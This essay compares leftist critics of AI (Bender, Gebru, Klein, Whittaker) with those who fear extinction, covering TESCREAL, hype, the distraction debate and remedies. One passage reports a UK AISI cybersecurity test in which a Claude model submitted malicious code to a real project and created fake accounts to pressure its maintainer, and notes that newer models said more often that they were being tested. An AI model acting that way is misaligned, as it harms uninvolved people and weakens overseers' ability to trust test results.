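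Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a language model probably learns something about meaning, as grammar captures something about it, but that what it learns is only an incomplete reflection of meaning. In a 2023 essay, Bender asked readers to imagine being locked in the National Library of Thailand without knowing any Thai, and with every illustrated or bilingual book removed. With enough time, they could work out which words go together and might even write convincing Thai, but they still wouldn't know what any of it was about. By the same reasoning, Claude's pattern for Texas reflects how the word relates to other words but isn't tied to the place.

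No experiment on a model's insides could refute this reply, because it makes contact with the world part of the definition of "meaning". As a result, we can learn little from it about what the model can do. Language models now prove new theorems, and a computer can check such a proof without a generous reader supplying the meaning. Someone can accept everything Bender says about meaning and still worry about what such a system will do with access to a bank account or a power grid.

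### Boosters and doomers

Bender also criticizes the people who describe the technology. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna argue that "boosters", who promise that AI will solve humanity's problems, and "doomers", who fear that it will end humanity, both assume AI is immensely powerful and bound to arrive. They say both groups draw attention to imaginary machines and away from the people whom real ones harm. Bender and Hanna suggest asking more ordinary questions about a product, such as what goes into it and what comes out, who tested it and how, who benefits, and what people can do if it harms them.

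The notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), a radio interview, link to an example of what asking such questions can reveal, a study of 25,000 workers which found that those who used AI saved an average of 3 per cent of their time. The finding was a useful correction to the sales talk of 2025. But the study covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and doomers are mainly worried about systems that do not exist yet.

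Gebru made the case more personally to Duran (2026) in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She said she felt as if she were in a zombie apocalypse, looking for people who didn't believe the story. When reporters ask how she knows that "magical machine gods don't exist", she replies that they are asking the wrong person. The burden of proof does lie with anyone who says that such a machine exists, but Bengio and Hinton are warning about one that companies are trying to build.

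She also told Duran that when the same billionaires promise utopia and warn of extinction, she hears a coded message that the good guys will bring about utopia if they control AI and anyone else will bring about the apocalypse. This describes some company founders well. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not trust Google to be the first to build AI that powerful.

Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking more about danger ahead of selling shares to the public, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell them. Either could be true. But if talk of danger counts as marketing both when a company sells shares and when it doesn't, it is hard to say what would count against her theory. Her charge of regulatory capture is easier to check, because reporters can compare it with the bills each company supports and opposes. In Democracy Now!'s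 *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that the companies want to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing law.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, give their account of where the talk of machine gods came from in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024. TESCREAL stands for seven movements with overlapping members.

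| Movement | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human limits | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, libertarian transhumanism of the 1980s and 1990s | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon transform everything | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space | Ben Goertzel |
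| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Donors should use evidence to do the most good they can | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority | William MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres ask why companies are spending fortunes on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, when nobody can say exactly what it is or how to test it. They argue that people chose this goal because the seven movements had taught them to expect utopia from it. Part of their evidence is that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had all taken an interest in superintelligence, were early investors in DeepMind, and that Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

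They then trace the movements back to eugenics, the programme of improving the human population by deciding who should have children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Later transhumanists replaced state coercion with genetic technology and parental choice, but Gebru and Torres think the movement kept the ambition and many of the prejudices of eugenics. Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and apologised for it in 2023. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity, he listed the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make this irrelevant.

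Descent from eugenics proves less than Gebru and Torres want it to. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics, and nobody rejects correlation because of that. Evidence that eugenic attitudes survive is more relevant, but a few quotations cannot show how common they are among thousands of people. Gebru and Torres's account of motives explains quite well why a few enthusiasts founded AI laboratories in the 2010s, but it is less useful for explaining investment in 2026, because Microsoft and Amazon did not need to hold such beliefs to invest in AI.

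The dispute is most substantial on longtermism. In a 2013 paper Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, a change too small to measure, would then save a hundred million lives on average. Gebru and Torres object that such sums let imaginary people count for more than living ones. Gebru heard a version of Bostrom's argument in 2015, when she asked Musk why he worried more about AI than about climate change. She told Duran he answered that climate change would not kill every single human and AI could. That difference is enormous to a longtermist, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. The objection is strong against Bostrom's arithmetic, but it does not apply to people who fear that AI will kill them and their children.

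Ozy Brennan objected in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, that the label groups together people who disagree substantially. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, while Goertzel has spent his career trying to build it. Many effective altruists donate money for mosquito nets and never think about space.

Gebru and Torres had already answered part of this objection in their paper. They accepted that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know of them, and claimed only that the ideologies drive the race. Torres had also argued in 2023 that accelerationists, who are also part of the alliance Klein describes, share the longtermists' dream of a vast civilisation in space and differ from them over how dangerous it will be to get there. That is a fair description of some leading thinkers, but not of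 the whole group, because the central dispute is whether to build AGI, and a label that puts Yudkowsky and Goertzel on the same side hides it.

The paper's recommendation doesn't depend on the TESCREAL label. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can then state what a system should do and under what conditions, and test whether it does. Gebru's favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving a language, which she praised to Scientific American. Some of the people she classes as TESCREALists also favour narrow systems, because they fear what a general one might do. But customers like having one program for everything. A hospital can test software that reads mammograms on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, but it can't test everything its staff might type into a chatbot.

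## Where the critics differ from each other and from those who fear extinction

The four critics blame different things for the harm AI does, and some of their arguments would hold even if the technology worked very well. The fear of extinction depends on AI being very capable at nearly everything but failing to do what its makers intended.

| | Main source of harm | Does the argument need AI to work badly? | Preferred remedy |
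|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Technology firms, fossil fuel companies and the state acting together | Partly: her claim about weak demand does, her claims about energy and war mostly don't | Local resistance, disarmament, rebuilt public services |
| Bender | Inflated claims that lead people to trust and buy text generators | Mostly | Refusing the hype, documentation, labour rights |
| Gebru | Companies chasing a general system at other people's expense | Partly | Documentation, legal liability, small systems for defined tasks |
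| Whittaker | Surveillance and concentrated power | No | Limits on data collection and on what agents can reach |
| People who fear extinction | Very capable systems whose goals nobody can check | No | Pauses, mandatory testing, international limits |

### Do the systems perform as claimed?

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that the AI events in the news since April were marketing rather than a transformation of civilisation. Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos found software flaws better than most security experts. OpenAI had disclosed a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta had then reported similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had each claimed a mathematical breakthrough. Coxon had left Anthropic, saying that both companies were gambling with everyone's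 lives in a rush towards self-improving superintelligence.

Gebru and Bender relied on what specialists said after the press releases. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarised the article, OpenAI's results impressed mathematicians at first but seemed less new on closer inspection. Some accused the company of plagiarism, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University suggested that it had used other people's work without proper credit. Gebru and Bender also pointed out that mathematics and programming suit these models unusually well because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to tune a model for them.

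Gebru and Bender's article soon became outdated on mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported further computer checks that confirmed it. Complaints like Buckmaster's are about who deserves credit for a result, and they give no reason to doubt this proof. In their September article, Gebru and Bender cited a statement in which hundreds of mathematicians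 warned that technology companies have a commercial motive to exaggerate. But eleven days before the article appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal had accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI could now solve major problems, even though they condemned companies for using famous ones as a benchmark.

Anthropic's claim about software flaws has held up fairly well too. Krebs on Security (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that it credited language models for the volume. That doesn't prove that a model beats most experts or that the internet is collapsing. The security firm VulnCheck, cited by Clubic (2026) in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded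 flaws, roughly the same share as before.

Gebru and Bender's point about checkable answers is the best thing in the article, and it still holds after the Riemann proof. A model that can prove theorems may still give bad legal advice or leave something important out of a patient's notes, because no computer can check those answers. Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", and when people worry that students will be left behind, she asks where everybody else is going. For most offices and classrooms that is still a reasonable question. But conceding that machines can do the tasks a computer can check is a significant concession, because those tasks include writing software and breaking into it, the abilities that worry people who fear losing control of AI.

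If AI worked about as well as its makers say, Klein's claim that nobody wants to pay for it would be wrong. Gebru's charge that companies sell faulty systems as superintelligent would be much weaker, and it would be harder for Bender and Hanna to call the machines doomers fear imaginary. The critics' objections to undocumented data, exploited labour and emissions would be unaffected, since none of these depends on how well the product works.

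Whittaker's argument grows stronger as AI becomes more capable. A program that can do a researcher's work gives whoever owns the data centres more power over everyone who has to rent it, and people will let a good agent read far more of their messages than they would a bad one. Klein's warning about "job-consuming AI" also becomes more serious. The argument for fearing extinction gains support for only one of its premises, because a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still do exactly what its developers want.

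### Who acts, the company or the machine?

Gebru and Bender object to the language of the hacking stories as much as to the claims. The introduction to Bianet's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), summarizes their argument that phrases such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models" shift responsibility from the companies to their products, which makes the products sound superhuman and helps the companies avoid answering for what they did. Gebru and Bender wrote that security experts saw the Hugging Face hack as a case of OpenAI neglecting basic precautions.

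In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon, a critic of the industry compares an AI model to a bridge. When a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or why it decided to collapse.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described a case from July 2026. The institute was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

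The critics' reading fits these facts well. People decided to connect the model to the internet and switch off the safeguards, and the maintainer had no part in the exercise. Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". By Gebru and Bender's reasoning, that wording shifts the blame from the company to the model, because dishonesty is a fault of character and people don't usually blame a company for someone else's character.

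Safety researchers can accept all of this and still think something is missing. A company can be fully responsible for a system that does things nobody asked it to do, much as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites, but settling who is to blame doesn't show what the system will do next. The institute found some evidence about that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when the testers asked about it separately. Better containment would address the carelessness with the internet connection, but the model's answers about harm would still be a poor guide to what it does.

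Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test. Bridges don't pose this problem, because a bridge carries the same load whether or not it is being inspected, and engineers can calculate that load in advance.

In a separate article on company heads who had begun calling for a slowdown, MIT Technology Review (2026) played down the hacking incidents by arguing that they pointed to badly trained models, not overly clever ones. But the existential-risk argument already assumes that training is unreliable, and a badly trained model that can break into computers is a small example of that.

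Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, takes a middle position: the systems are not going rogue, but they still pose risks.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper. Within days Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but said that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these. They wanted attention on exploited workers, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic text and images, and concentrated power. They also wanted laws requiring companies to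 disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Gebru told Duran that such letters appear every few years, and mentioned one from the same institute in 2015.

Whittaker's complaint is about whose danger counts. In the interview that Belshaw quoted, she said that AI already threatens low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and countries close to climate catastrophe, and that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that these threats don't matter until then. That is a fair criticism of anyone who proposes to wait. It doesn't show that the risk of extinction is unreal, and extinction would also kill the people she lists.

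Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

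This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that frightening people about extinction makes them stop caring about bias or jobs. But a survey respondent can be very worried about everything at once, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and weapons. An experiment with a few headlines can't show whether months of coverage draw attention away from such subjects.

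Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, wrote that the alarm of 2026 had led more US lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, though the bipartisan safety bill in Congress had stalled. She also thought the alarm helped the companies by making their products seem awesome. According to Goodman, company heads joined Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. These are close to the self-policing that Gebru had warned about.

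California is a better test because it has considered both kinds of law. In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill that makes the largest developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and another that regulates companion chatbots. He vetoed a third that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. A year earlier he had vetoed a tougher bill on catastrophic risk. Business groups had opposed both vetoed bills, so industry pressure explains the pattern better than competition between present and future harms.

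The critics have most reason to feel outmatched on funding. DAIR started with $3.7 million, whereas in early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI catastrophe, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round. That money probably would not otherwise have gone to labour rights or bias audits, though, since the same donors' other causes include malaria and farm animals. Later that year ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for AI that serves people and communities.

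### What should be done?

Of the proposed remedies, opposition to data centres has moved fastest. Taylor told The Intercept that it crosses party lines and shows people rejecting a future they had been told was inevitable. After the US midterm elections, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, stated that voters had widely rejected the build-out. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded more cautiously that AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures.

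A town that refuses a data centre protects its water and electricity bills, and may also slow the training of the next model a little. But the company can build somewhere else, and a town that refuses data centres turns away those that would serve hospitals as well as those that would serve an army.

Klein has larger ambitions. She said in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power". Taylor expects the industry's circular borrowing to end in a crash like the one in 2008, and she and Klein want to use the crash to demand better public services, as Americans did in the Depression. This reverses the pattern Klein described in *The Shock Doctrine*, because the public would be ready to exploit the disaster first. The plan offers little if the crash doesn't come.

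Klein has also called for a new disarmament movement, which brings her closest to Bengio. Both take the treaties that limited nuclear weapons as a model. Klein mainly fears armies relying on systems that make mistakes, while Bengio also fears systems too capable to control. A ban on AI in nuclear command would address both concerns.

Gebru's proposals come from engineering. She told The Markup that she once designed circuits and that her paper *Datasheets for Datasets* borrowed a practice from that work. Manufacturers supply each electronic component with a sheet that states what it does and under what conditions it works. Gebru and her co-authors wanted every dataset to come with a similar sheet stating who collected it, how, and what it is suitable for. Mandatory safety testing would instead measure what the finished model can do, but outside testers would do their job better if they also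 knew what was in the training data.

Labour rights and safety also overlap in laws that protect employees who speak up. Google pushed Gebru out after a dispute over a paper, and Coxon resigned before giving his warning. Such laws would help people in either position, and California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk includes this protection.

Whittaker wants companies to keep AI agents out of an app unless its developer has agreed to let them in. This would also limit the damage a misbehaving agent could do. But her concern for privacy conflicts with other safety work, such as monitoring users, which Marlinspike objects to.

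The critics differ most from those who fear extinction over calls to stop AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon signed it. None of the four critics was among the prominent signatories named in news reports at the launch. Gebru opposes the attempt to build a general system, so she and the signatories want companies to stop much the same thing. But the statement treats superintelligence as a real prospect, and she regards that idea as part of the sales pitch. Mistrust is also an obstacle to cooperation. The notes to Bender and Hanna's November episode refer to "AI safety" people as "grifters".

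Some writers on the left have combined the two positions. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* sets aside whether extinction will happen and asks why private companies should have such power over the future.

The combination has limits. A company could document its data, pay its workers well, run on solar power and keep its users' conversations private. That would meet most of the critics' demands, but people who fear extinction would still want to stop the company from training a far more capable model. A treaty that allowed only three closely inspected laboratories to build such models would relieve many of those people, but Whittaker would see it as the concentrated power she has spent years opposing,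 now guaranteed by governments.
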